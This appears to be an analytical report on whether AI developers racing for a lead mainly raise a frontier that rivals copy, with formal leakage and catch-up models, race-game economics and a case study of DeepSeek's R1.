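# Does racing for an AI lead mainly raise a frontier that rivals then copy?

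## The question and the terms it needs

Some developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say they must hurry because a rival they distrust would otherwise build the most capable systems first. The rival can be another company in the same country, but most of the public argument concerns the United States and China. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, argued in a May 2026 policy paper that democracies rather than authoritarian regimes must lead in developing and deploying AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives a similar reason for building AI at all, writing that holding back would deprive humanity of the benefits or place AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. Amodei also asks companies to slow down in a way that would preserve the United States' lead.

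Racing for a lead is worthwhile only if the leader keeps a fair part of what it gains. Economists use the term "appropriability" for the degree to which an innovator, rather than its imitators, captures the benefits of an innovation. If a rival can copy most of each advance within months, the leader's spending advances them both.

The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached at a given date, and the public frontier is the highest capability among released models. A leader is a developer at the frontier, and a follower is one behind it. As of December 2026, the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the nearest followers are Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts the American labs six to nine months ahead, with roughly seven times China's compute, the computing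 power used to train, test and run models. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States.

### The worry, step by step

1. A developer fears that a rival will take the lead, so it pushes capabilities forward faster than it otherwise would.
2. Part of the advance leaks: the rival learns from it, copies it or steals it.
3. The rival therefore ends up more capable than it would have been had the leader gone slower.
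4. So the race may have bought little lead, at the price of a faster rival.

It is well documented that some of a leader's advances leak to rivals, but how much leaks is much less certain, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on that amount. Racing is reasonably worthwhile for a leader that loses a tenth of each advance to a competitor, but mostly helps the competitor if the loss is nine tenths. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considers the extreme case and calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can acquire most of it overnight by copying or theft.

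If a follower depends on the leader's advances, slowing the leader also slows the follower. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal of August 2026, argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. *America First*, an essay from the same summer, points out that this fits badly with another common claim, that China would overtake the United States as soon as the United States slowed. The same people sometimes hold both views. Both can be partly true, since a follower might slow down and still pass a leader that had slowed even more, but anyone who holds both needs to explain how much they expect each country to slow.

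### Three outcomes that get confused

Whether a race helped can be judged by at least three measures: what the rival's models can do, the gap between the leader and the rival, and the date at which the rival reaches some dangerous level of capability. A race can improve one measure and worsen the others. Suppose the leader starts at 100 points on a capability scale and the rival at 95. If the leader goes slowly, it gains 10 points in a year and the rival gains 9, so the gap grows to 6. If the leader races, it gains 20 and the rival, with more to copy, gains 17. The gap then grows to 8, but the rival is more capable than it would have been and reaches a dangerous level sooner.

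| | Leader goes slowly | Leader races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader after one year | 110 | 120 |
| Follower after one year | 104 | 112 |
| Gap in points | 6 | 8 |
| Time since the leader was at the follower's level | 7.2 months | 4.8 months |
| Follower reaches 110 | month 20 | month 11 |

The racing leader can truthfully report a wider capability gap, but its critics are also right that the follower is now fewer months behind, is 8 points stronger, and will reach 110 nine months sooner.

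Which outcome matters most depends on what one fears. People who see AI as a contest for power look at the gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), a statistical analysis of benchmark scores, measures the gap because it "changes who controls the future". Other harms depend on what the rival can do, whoever is ahead. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese models able to replicate the hacking skills of the best American ones would make intrusions by Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon faster and harder to detect. Both groups have already broken into American infrastructure and telephone networks. Better American models might help the defenders, so the gap matters here too, but the damage can occur even if China is behind. People who want time to make models safe care most about the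 date. Amodei argues that spending even an extra year or two on safety before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

### What "mainly" is measured against

Whether a race mainly raises a frontier for others to copy depends on where the rival would be if the leader had gone slower, which nobody observes. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what the gap between the United States and China would look like if the United States slowed down. In the made-up case, racing gave the leader 10 extra points and the follower 8, so it mainly lifted the rival. If the follower had gained only 2, racing would mainly have widened the lead.

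A follower that stays six months behind the leader for three years might be making all its own discoveries at the leader's speed, or it might be relying on the leader's advances. Its position over time would look the same either way. This report therefore divides the follower's progress into "own research", which it would make without help from the leader's advances, and "leakage", which comes from those advances through any channel. tilmanr and Schaeffer draw a similar line between "homegrown" and "US-derived" capabilities, but they count smuggled chips as US-derived. Those chips matter a great deal to China's strength, but this report does not count them as leakage. They would work just as well if no American lab had trained a better model that year, so slowing the labs would not remove them.

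Measuring directly how much copying helps would take an experiment. CNAS describes one for distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs or judgments of another. Researchers would train a Chinese developer's base model twice under identical conditions, once with the borrowed data and once without, and compare the results. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and training runs on that scale cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Patterns in test scores are a poor substitute. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and software than in abstract puzzles, but this could equally be because science and software are easier to copy or because Chinese companies put their limited resources into the most profitable areas.

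*America First*, which concedes that its own argument is speculation, asks for a published figure showing what proportion of each release by a lab outside the United States derives from public American models. Even that figure would not establish the counterfactual, which is what the lab would have built without those models. A company that borrows training data from a rival's model might otherwise have bought or written the data, at greater expense and some months later. Borrowing then saves it only the delay and the extra expense, which can be worth much less than everything it borrowed. The follower's effort may also depend on the race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) notes that each side fears falling behind the other, so if the leader slowed, the follower might spend less, or it might see its chance and spend more.

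### How a model is made, and what a lead consists of

A large language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. In pre-training, developers run huge amounts of text through the model, including much of the public internet, and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This is how the model learns a broad range of facts and patterns. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, developers train the model to imitate particularly high-quality solutions. In reinforcement learning, they give it hard problems, check its answers automatically or with another model, and reward successful attempts, which makes the model more likely to use the same strategies again.

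Improvements at one of these stages carry over to the next. CNAS explains that a fine-tuned model solves more of the problems in reinforcement learning, so it has more successes to learn from, and developers can then use the resulting model's output in the next round of pre-training. A follower that borrows from a leader at one stage therefore starts the next stage with a better model.

*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) lists what others could take from a leading AI developer: the models themselves and the three inputs that go into them, which are algorithms, data and hardware. Helen Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and formerly sat on OpenAI's board.

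The weights are the finished product. For a leading model, the file is probably several terabytes, which makes it awkward but certainly possible to smuggle out. Whoever has it can run and modify the model without the team, the months of research, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. Algorithmic secrets are the designs, training recipes and practical tricks, and a valuable one may fit in a single sentence. Training data includes text collections of many trillions of words, carefully written examples, and rankings of competing answers. The most sensitive hardware secrets are chip designs, but these are of little use to a thief without a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC owns nearly all of those.

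Know-how (methods, recipes, data and practical skill) is much easier for rivals to take than compute. This point was central to an earlier AI Futures Project post on why it expected America to stay ahead. The post argued that "algorithmic secrets are leaky", so no big company gets far ahead on ideas and the number of chips decides who leads. Parrack likewise considers a few months' lead in research much less important than America's compute advantage of about nine to one. If they are right, the worry that rivals will copy the leader's advances applies fully to know-how but only weakly to compute. A leader whose secrets all leaked could still run more experiments and more copies of its models than the follower.

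### Five ways an advance gets out

Distillation means that a follower trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs, or on the stronger model's ratings of answers. Theft covers hackers and insiders who take documents, code, data or, in the worst case, the weights. Staff moves spread know-how when researchers change employers. Publication includes research papers, the technical summaries that accompany a release, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Demonstration means that a working system proves something is possible and gives everyone else a rough idea of which approaches to try.

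The channels differ in how much they transfer. Stolen weights give a rival the whole model at once. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot do that. It lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of training, mostly by supplying data, and Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies follow so closely. CNAS gives distillation more weight, partly because it thinks well-run firms in a cutthroat market would hardly go to such trouble for nothing. It is fair to infer from this that distillation is worth the effort, but the argument is little help in estimating what share of the firms' progress comes from it.

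The channels also reach different frontiers. Customers can distill only from a model they can query, and rivals can learn from a demonstration only if it is public, but a thief or a departing researcher may know about systems that the company has not released. For example, Anthropic's employees had access to a model called Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it. *America First* raises the possibility that a leader could hold back its best models, cutting off some of the channels while its internal research continued.

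An advance may need to reach only one rival before others can copy it. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distill from that developer. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports industry talk that China's other labs build on the base model DeepSeek releases openly and close the remaining gap in post-training. Ideas also spread from China to America and between American labs. *America First* credits Chinese labs with techniques that have since become central to American models, and the AI Futures Project describes OpenAI and Anthropic routinely taking each other's ideas.

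### Lag and catch-up time

When people say that a follower is six months behind, they normally mean its lag, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped today. Anyone deciding whether a pause is safe needs to know the catch-up time rather than the lag.

A follower's lag differs from the time it would need to catch up with a halted leader when the follower depends on leakage. Suppose the leader and follower both advance one point a month, with the follower 6 points, or six months, behind. Of the follower's monthly point, 0.2 comes from its own research and 0.8 from leakage, which shrinks in proportion to the gap because less is left to copy. If the leader halts, the follower still gains nearly a full point in the first month. When the gap is down to 3 points, leakage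 has halved to 0.4 and the follower advances 0.6 points a month. Near the end, it gains little more than the 0.2 from its own research. It draws level after about twelve months, twice its lag. If the whole point had come from its own research, it would have needed six months.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the same figures, a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time. They come from the AI Futures Project and are judgments, since no leader has stopped and so no one has been able to measure how long catching up takes. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* comes closest to an estimate from data. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of capability that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The paper puts the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, at between four and five and a half months. By extending the Chinese trend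 line, it projects that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its launch. But that trend formed while American companies kept releasing better models to learn from. If the leader stopped, catching up could take longer, and the more the follower had relied on leakage, the longer it would take.

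## Formal models of a race in which the follower copies

The follower that trails by six months but needs twelve to draw level comes from a model that Gan published in November 2026. Gan wanted to know how long two rival powers could keep up an agreement to pause AI development, and the answer depends on how fast a follower moves while the leader stands still. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's speed has two parts:

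follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the capability the follower gains from its own research, in points a month. G is its gap to the leader in points, and δ (delta) is the leakage rate, the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. In the earlier example of a follower 6 points behind, a was 0.2 and δ about 0.13. Copying adds nothing when the gap is zero, so it can bring a follower up to the leader but never past it.

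### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Suppose the leader stops. The gap then shrinks by a + δG points a month, because own research removes a fixed amount and leakage removes a fixed fraction of whatever remains. Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

where e is the constant 2.718. Setting this to zero and solving for t gives the catch-up time, T*:

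T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from leakage to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. Leakage's share of the follower's progress at that moment is u/(1 + u), so if u is 4, leakage makes up 80% of it.

To get the lag, Gan assumes that the follower was keeping pace before the halt. Both sides were then moving at a + δG₀ points a month, and the leader was at the follower's present level G₀/(a + δG₀) months ago. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag leaves a formula that depends only on u:

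catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u

With no leakage the ratio is 1, and it rises without limit as leakage grows. Anyone who knew both the lag and the catch-up time could therefore work backwards to the share of the follower's progress that comes from leakage, which is what Gan does:

| Lag | Catch-up time | Ratio | u | Leakage share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% |
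| 6 months | 12 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |

Both inputs, however, are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and China's catch-up time at about a year. The group gives no derivation, but says it chose a catch-up time longer than the lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The twelve-month estimate therefore already reflects a belief about leakage, which the formula converts back into a percentage. Gan acknowledges this and labels the share "model implied, not directly measured".

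The estimated leakage share is also sensitive to the guessed catch-up time. With the lag held at six months, a catch-up time of nine months would imply a share of 58%, and eighteen months would imply 94%.

Compute estimates allow a rough check instead. Gan also fits a fuller version of the model, in which research speeds up over time. In that fit, leakage supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, and the follower's own research must run at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace, so a country could reach 13% with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Wang and Parrack estimate that China has far more, between a ninth and a seventh of America's total, which under the same rule would allow 33% to 38% of the leader's pace.

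Gan reports cases on either side of that range, with the lag still at six months. A follower whose own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace gets 61% of its progress from leakage and catches up in 9.1 months. At 42% of the leader's pace, the leakage share is 41% and the catch-up time is 7.6 months. Judged by compute, then, leakage would supply roughly half of China's progress. This assumes that Chinese labs devote the same fraction of their chips to research as American labs do and use them equally well. Either assumption could be wrong, but the estimate at least starts from chips, which can be counted, unlike a catch-up time.

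### What a leader gains by speeding up

Now let the leader keep moving at v points a month. The gap changes by v − a − δG each month, and Gan shows that it heads for the level at which these terms cancel:

settled gap = (v − a)/δ

The leader will keep its lead indefinitely if its research is faster than the follower's own, however much leaks, but will eventually lose it if its research is slower and both keep going.

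The next step is this report's own derivation and is not in Gan's paper. Once the gap has settled it stays constant, so the follower must be moving at v points a month too. The leader covered the gap at that same speed, which means that the lag is the settled gap divided by v:

lag = (1 − a/v)/δ

The fraction a/v is the part of the follower's progress that comes from its own research, so the term in brackets is the leakage share. Because that share cannot exceed 1, the lag cannot exceed 1/δ however fast the leader goes. With a leakage rate of 0.1 a month, the limit is ten months. The table compares two ways the leader could try to get further ahead when the follower's own research adds 0.25 points a month.

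| | Leader's speed 1, δ = 0.1 | Leader's speed 2, δ = 0.1 | Leader's speed 1, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's speed | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Settled gap in points | 7.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Lag in months | 7.5 | 8.75 | 15 |
| Catch-up time in months | 13.9 | 20.8 | 27.7 |

Doubling the leader's speed eventually doubles the follower's speed, and adds only about five weeks to the lag. Halving the leakage rate doubles the lag without making the follower faster.

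The bottom row is more favorable to racing. Putting the settled gap into Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of ln(v/a)/δ, which has no upper limit and grows by about seven months with each doubling of the leader's speed. A leader that plans to race now and pause later does get a longer pause, but the follower will also be much more capable when that pause begins.

All of this takes time, and the timing matters for whether a race mainly helps the leader. In Gan's solution, any departure from the settled gap fades by the factor e^(−δt). If the leader makes a single leap and then returns to its old speed, the follower will have gained 1 − e^(−δt) of the leap after t months. A lasting increase in speed passes on more slowly, because the newest advances have had the least time to leak. The follower's share of the leader's extra progress is then 1 − (1 − e^(−δt))/(δt). With a leakage rate of 0.1:

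| Months since the change | Share of a one-off leap that has reached the follower | Share of the extra progress from a lasting speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45% | 25% |
| 12 | 70% | 42% |
| 24 | 91% | 62% |
| 36 | 97% | 73% |

If the leader makes a one-off leap, the follower has copied half of it after seven months. If the leader speeds up lastingly, the follower has matched half of the extra progress after about 16 months. In this model, a race mostly benefits the leader if it ends before then, and the follower if it lasts longer.

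These percentages measure something different from Gan's 80%. The leakage share is the part of the follower's total progress that comes from copying, including copying advances the leader would have made anyway. The question about racing concerns only the extra advances. In the example, leakage makes up 75% of the follower's progress before the leader speeds up, but only 42% of the extra progress has reached the follower after a year. The two measures are related because, under the lag formula, the leakage rate equals the leakage share divided by the lag. For a follower six months behind, a share of 80% implies a rate of 0.13 per month, and a share of 50% implies 0.08. The follower would have half of the extra progress after 12 months in the first case and 19 in the second.

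The lag is also misleading early in a race. When the leader in the example doubles its speed, the follower's lag first falls from 7.5 months to about 6 after half a year. It returns to 7.5 around month 14, then rises slowly towards 8.75. The lag falls at first because the follower has begun to speed up while still passing through levels that the leader crossed slowly. For the same reason, the racing leader's gap grew while its lead in months shrank in the made-up case at the start of this report. An observer who checked the lag after six months could conclude too early that racing had failed.

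Cutting leakage appears to help less in Gan's own figures than in the table. In the fuller model, halving the leakage rate raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Those calculations start from today's gap. If the leader kept moving, lower leakage would also let the gap widen, but slowly. At a leakage rate of 0.05, the gap would take 14 months to move halfway to its new level. This supports the AI Futures Project's suggestion that slowing down while "sprinting to increase security" could leave the United States with a larger lead by the time AI surpasses humans. The group warns that racing with poor security could give China the same systems right after American companies build them.

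### Where the assumptions could fail

The lag has a ceiling only if leakage keeps growing with the gap. A wider gap gives the follower more to copy, but copying takes engineers and chips, and the follower has a limited supply of both. Suppose the follower in the example could copy at most 1 point a month. Its top speed would be 1.25 points a month, so a leader moving at 2 would pull away by 0.75 points every month and the lag would have no ceiling. Racing would then look much better, because the leader would keep every advance beyond what the follower could copy.

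Other ways of copying would make racing look worse. A thief who takes a model's weights closes the whole gap to that model in a day. If a follower reproduces each release after a fixed delay, the leader can't extend its lead in time by going faster. A lag that stayed roughly constant for years would fit fixed-delay copying and Gan's formula equally well, but the two imply different outcomes if the leader suddenly sped up.

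The follower's own research is also unlikely to stay fixed. In Gan's fuller model, it grows with the follower's compute, which shortens the catch-up time even when neither side is advancing. If both countries observed a pause for 24 months and the follower then broke it, the follower would need 5.7 months to reach the frozen frontier, down from 12 at the start of the pause. Own research also becomes more productive in this model as the follower's AI improves. Some of that improvement was copied, so the follower would not have made the resulting gains without the leader, but Gan counts them as own research. The term is therefore broader in Gan's equation than in this report, and the 81% may understate how much the follower's progress depends on the leader.

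Constant speeds are the least realistic assumption if AI systems take over AI research. In Gan's scenario, the leader needs 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 of those months and the second half takes three. A follower only a few months behind could then be much less capable than the leader.

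The maximum lag is also shorter when the leader accelerates. If the leader's speed grows at a rate g and the follower's own research is negligible, the same reasoning as before gives a lag of ln(1 + g/δ)/g. At a growth rate of 10% a month and a leakage rate of 0.1, that is about seven months instead of ten. The gap in points, however, grows without limit. Racing under these conditions would give the leader less time ahead of its rival but a larger advantage during that time. Which matters more depends on what the leader could do with a few months of greatly superior AI.

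### When know-how leaks but compute does not

Gan's equation treats capability as one quantity that leaks at one rate. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates know-how from compute. In its model, a developer's performance depends on how much it spends on compute and how efficiently it turns that spending into performance. Efficiency rises as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. In the basic version, every developer gets each improvement at the same time, which amounts to know-how leaking instantly and completely.

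Rising efficiency lowers the cost of reaching any given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Rising efficiency also raises the performance that any given budget can achieve, which they call the performance effect. The developer with the largest budget benefits from the same improvement, so it reaches new capabilities while followers are still reaching its earlier ones.

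In image recognition, the compute needed for a fixed result halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, a follower with an eighth of the leader's compute would need three halvings, or 27 months, to reach the leader's present performance, even if both learned every new technique at the same time. The length of a lead can therefore depend on the ratio of their compute rather than on secrecy. Efficiency in other kinds of AI may improve faster or slower, so this is not a forecast for language models.

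If this is right, a leader keeps more of the benefit from spending on chips than from spending on research ideas. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest investors have raised their spending much faster than others, which widens the lead.

They also relax the assumption of equal access. By 2023 the leading companies had largely stopped publishing their methods. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4. Improvements then spread mainly when employees changed companies or rivals had the same idea independently.

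The leader's advantage shrinks in this model when better performance stops being useful. Software that reads handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that larger budgets brought almost no improvement while smaller developers caught up. A dangerous capability could have a similar ceiling. Once a rival reaches it, the leader's further progress matters only if it helps with defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that such progress would often help in cybersecurity but doubt that it would in biotechnology.

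### Whether leakage makes leaders race harder

In the models so far, the leader's speed is given. But leakage should also affect how fast a leader wants to go, and economists disagree about whether it encourages or discourages speed. The traditional view in growth theory is that imitation discourages innovation, because inventors expect less profit from an invention if they think rivals will soon copy it.

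Aghion, Harris and colleagues reach a more complicated answer in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2000; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2001). They model an economy of many industries with two firms each, in which a firm that has fallen behind must draw level before it can take the lead. A firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profit if it succeeds and its profit if it does not, and that difference is often largest when the two firms are level.

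Under their profit formula, if an industry's two products are perfect substitutes, firms with equal costs compete their profits down to nothing. If each innovation cuts a firm's costs by 12%, a firm one step ahead earns about 12% of the industry's revenue, and a second step adds only 10.5% of revenue. A firm that catches up still earns nothing, but it gains the chance to move ahead.

Imitation reduces the reward for getting ahead, but it also puts firms level with each other more often, which is when they invest the most. Aghion and colleagues find that a little imitation almost always speeds up growth, except in some cases where competition is already close to its maximum. A lot of imitation always slows growth, which falls to zero as copying becomes effortless. They also cite a 1991 model by Mookherjee and Ray that is closer to Gan's set-up, with one dominant firm whose technology spreads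 to a fringe of smaller competitors. In that model too, faster spread sometimes makes the dominant firm innovate faster to escape the fringe.

Applied to AI, this would mean that the leader's speed v depends partly on the leakage rate. Some leakage would speed up the leader, and also the follower, which ends up at the leader's speed. Imitation encourages innovation by turning lopsided contests into close ones, so the effect should be stronger between the United States and China, where there is a clear laggard, than among American companies that are already nearly level. It is uncertain how far the analogy holds, because the firms in the model care only about profit, while a government that fears losing a war might race at any leakage rate.

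There is less theory about distillation in particular. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a small company that trains on a larger one's outputs, saves the cost of acquiring data and undercuts the larger one on price. Distillation can benefit users by raising the quality of the models on the market. That fits the finding that some imitation can be good for progress, but the company that paid for the research may still earn lower profits.

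A lead lasts longer if rivals cannot see it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can each choose any speed up to some maximum. Safety research advances at a fraction of that maximum, and if either firm gets ahead of it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high they can keep to the pace of safety research without outside enforcement.

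In between, the result depends on how long each firm keeps a new model internal before deploying it. A firm that secretly breaks the arrangement can run at full speed during that time while its rival holds back. If the delay is L months, the firm emerges with a lead of L(1 − s). With a six-month delay and safety research at half of full speed, the lead is worth three months of full-speed progress. The rival then starts racing too, but both now move at the same speed, so the lead remains. A longer delay makes secret racing more tempting, and past a certain length the arrangement collapses. *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper of the same year, has a related result, in which firms push the frontier further when they are slow to notice that a rival has stopped.

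Nothing leaks in either model. Adding Gan's leakage to the first would weaken the temptation, because the secret lead would no longer last. At a rate of 0.1, half of it would be gone seven months after the firm deployed the model. But the delay itself also protects the leader. Suppose that rivals can copy only deployed models and that the leader always holds its models back for L months. The public frontier then settles ahead of the follower just as before, and the leader's internal models are a further L months ahead of the public frontier:

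lag behind the internal frontier = L + (1 − a/v)/δ

This formula is also original to this report. Each month that a company delays release adds a month to its real lead. A company that held its models back for six weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would be 9 months ahead internally when outsiders saw a lead of 7.5 months. Unless spies or departing employees leak the company's secrets, this secrecy therefore makes racing more rewarding and restraint harder to verify.

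Much of the disagreement depends on how a lead is rewarded. If a company earns money for as long as it stays ahead, leakage shortens the earnings, and it encourages racing only where firms that are level earn very little. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep any lead they gain, so they have more reason to sprint than firms whose lead would leak away. If the prize goes to whoever first reaches some milestone, such as AI that can do all AI research, leakage hardly affects the order in which firms reach it. In Gan's model, the follower can pass the leader only through its own research, not by copying.

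For a leader who cares about arriving first, a high leakage share is therefore a reason to slow down. In Gan's calibration, where leakage supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, the leader could cut research from 50% of its compute to 0.86% and still arrive first. But its lead would shrink almost to nothing on the way, and if the follower's own research turned out to be even slightly stronger than the leader had assumed, the leader would have no time left to respond.

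## DeepSeek in 2025: what was copied and what was invented

The formal models treat leakage as a single rate, which nobody has measured. Examining the parts of one follower's model is cruder, but it shows what kinds of things leak and how quickly. The best case is R1, a model from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, because the company published most of its method along with the weights.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length in a "chain of thought" before it answers. In December DeepSeek released V3, a conventional language model, and in January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on the same base. On Monday 27 January the chip designer Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value, and Obsolete's *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies* puts the losses across the market at nearly $1 trillion. *DeepSeek-R1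 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed paper published in *Nature* on 17 September 2025, describes how DeepSeek trained R1.

The table compares R1 with o1 and R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained first. The scores come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper. DeepSeek found o1 hard to access from mainland China, so it used OpenAI's figures for that model.

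| Test | o1 (December 2024) | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 79.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 63.4% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.7% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Aider, editing code in several languages | 61.7% | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA, little-known facts | 47.0% | 30.3% | 30.1% |

R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and contest programming, where a computer can check the answers, but stayed well behind on factual knowledge. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, four months after o1-preview. R1's mathematics scores matched those of a version of o1 released in December, so in mathematics it was about one month behind the public frontier. It was further behind OpenAI's best internal model. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* pointed out at the time that OpenAI already had a successor,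 o3, that few people could use.

### What DeepSeek took from public research

Most of the foundations were American and several years old. V3 is a Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly every large language model now uses. It is also a "mixture of experts", in which each layer contains many small networks and each fragment of text goes to only a few of them. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) for each fragment. Google researchers had built very large mixture-of-experts models by 2021.

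DeepSeek's reasoning stage also drew on published research. A 2022 Google paper showed that models solve more problems when they write out the intermediate steps. That same year, OpenAI described the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It had published PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm, in 2017. DeepSeek cites all of this work.

DeepSeek could hardly have built R1 without these papers, so its use of them is leakage in the full sense. But that leakage has little to do with racing in 2024. The papers would still have been available if American companies had slowed down that year, and the leading companies had largely stopped publishing such methods by 2023. The pace of the race could have affected only whatever DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's more recent work.

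### What DeepSeek developed itself

Multi-head latent attention makes a model cheaper to run. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for each earlier fragment of text to avoid recomputing them, and in a long answer these take up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's method compresses the results for each fragment into a much shorter list of numbers, from which the model can recover what it needs. This especially helps reasoning models, whose answers can run to tens of thousands of fragments.

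The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes other efficiency gains. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and computing time than the usual 16-bit ones, and was the first developer to show publicly that this works for a very large model. It also found a simpler way to spread work evenly among the experts, by raising a small bias for any expert that receives too little work and lowering it for any that receives too much.

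Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is DeepSeek's algorithm for reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, 16 in R1's case, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − mean)/standard deviation

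If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. PPO gets its baseline from a second model, usually about as large as the first, which learns to predict the reward, while GRPO doesn't need one. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its common default setting but nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO mainly saves memory and tuning effort.

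R1-Zero was the most surprising part because DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. It gave V3's base model problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and rewarded it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Guo and colleagues report that the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when they took the most common of many answers to each question. The answers grew longer, and the model checked its own work more often. After about 8,000 training steps, its use of the word "wait" rose sharply.

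R1-Zero's answers were hard to read, however, and mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, which V3 and human annotators had rewritten in a more natural style. DeepSeek then ran two more rounds of reinforcement learning, with fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples in between. These steps added only 2 percentage points in competition mathematics, but they raised the code-editing score from 12% to 53%. R1 therefore did learn from worked examples, mostly ones that DeepSeek's own models had produced.

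DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024 and latent attention in May 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so it cannot have copied either from o1. It is harder to tell whether the method behind R1-Zero was copied or invented. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one commenter asked whether the big labs had already found the method obvious. OpenAI had announced that it trained o1 by reinforcement learning, but had not explained how. DeepSeek may well have reinvented something that OpenAI already had, doing the work itself but with the advantage of knowing that it would succeed.

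Two days after Nvidia's shares fell, Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which called V3 "the real innovation" and praised how it stored intermediate results and used the mixture-of-experts method. He was much less interested in R1, which he saw as an approximate copy of o1. As a competitor, he had more reason to play down DeepSeek's engineering than to praise it.

### What it may have taken from OpenAI's outputs

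In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid, but it did not publish the evidence at the time. Amodei told ChinaTalk soon afterwards that he had not examined the claim, and he would not take a side.

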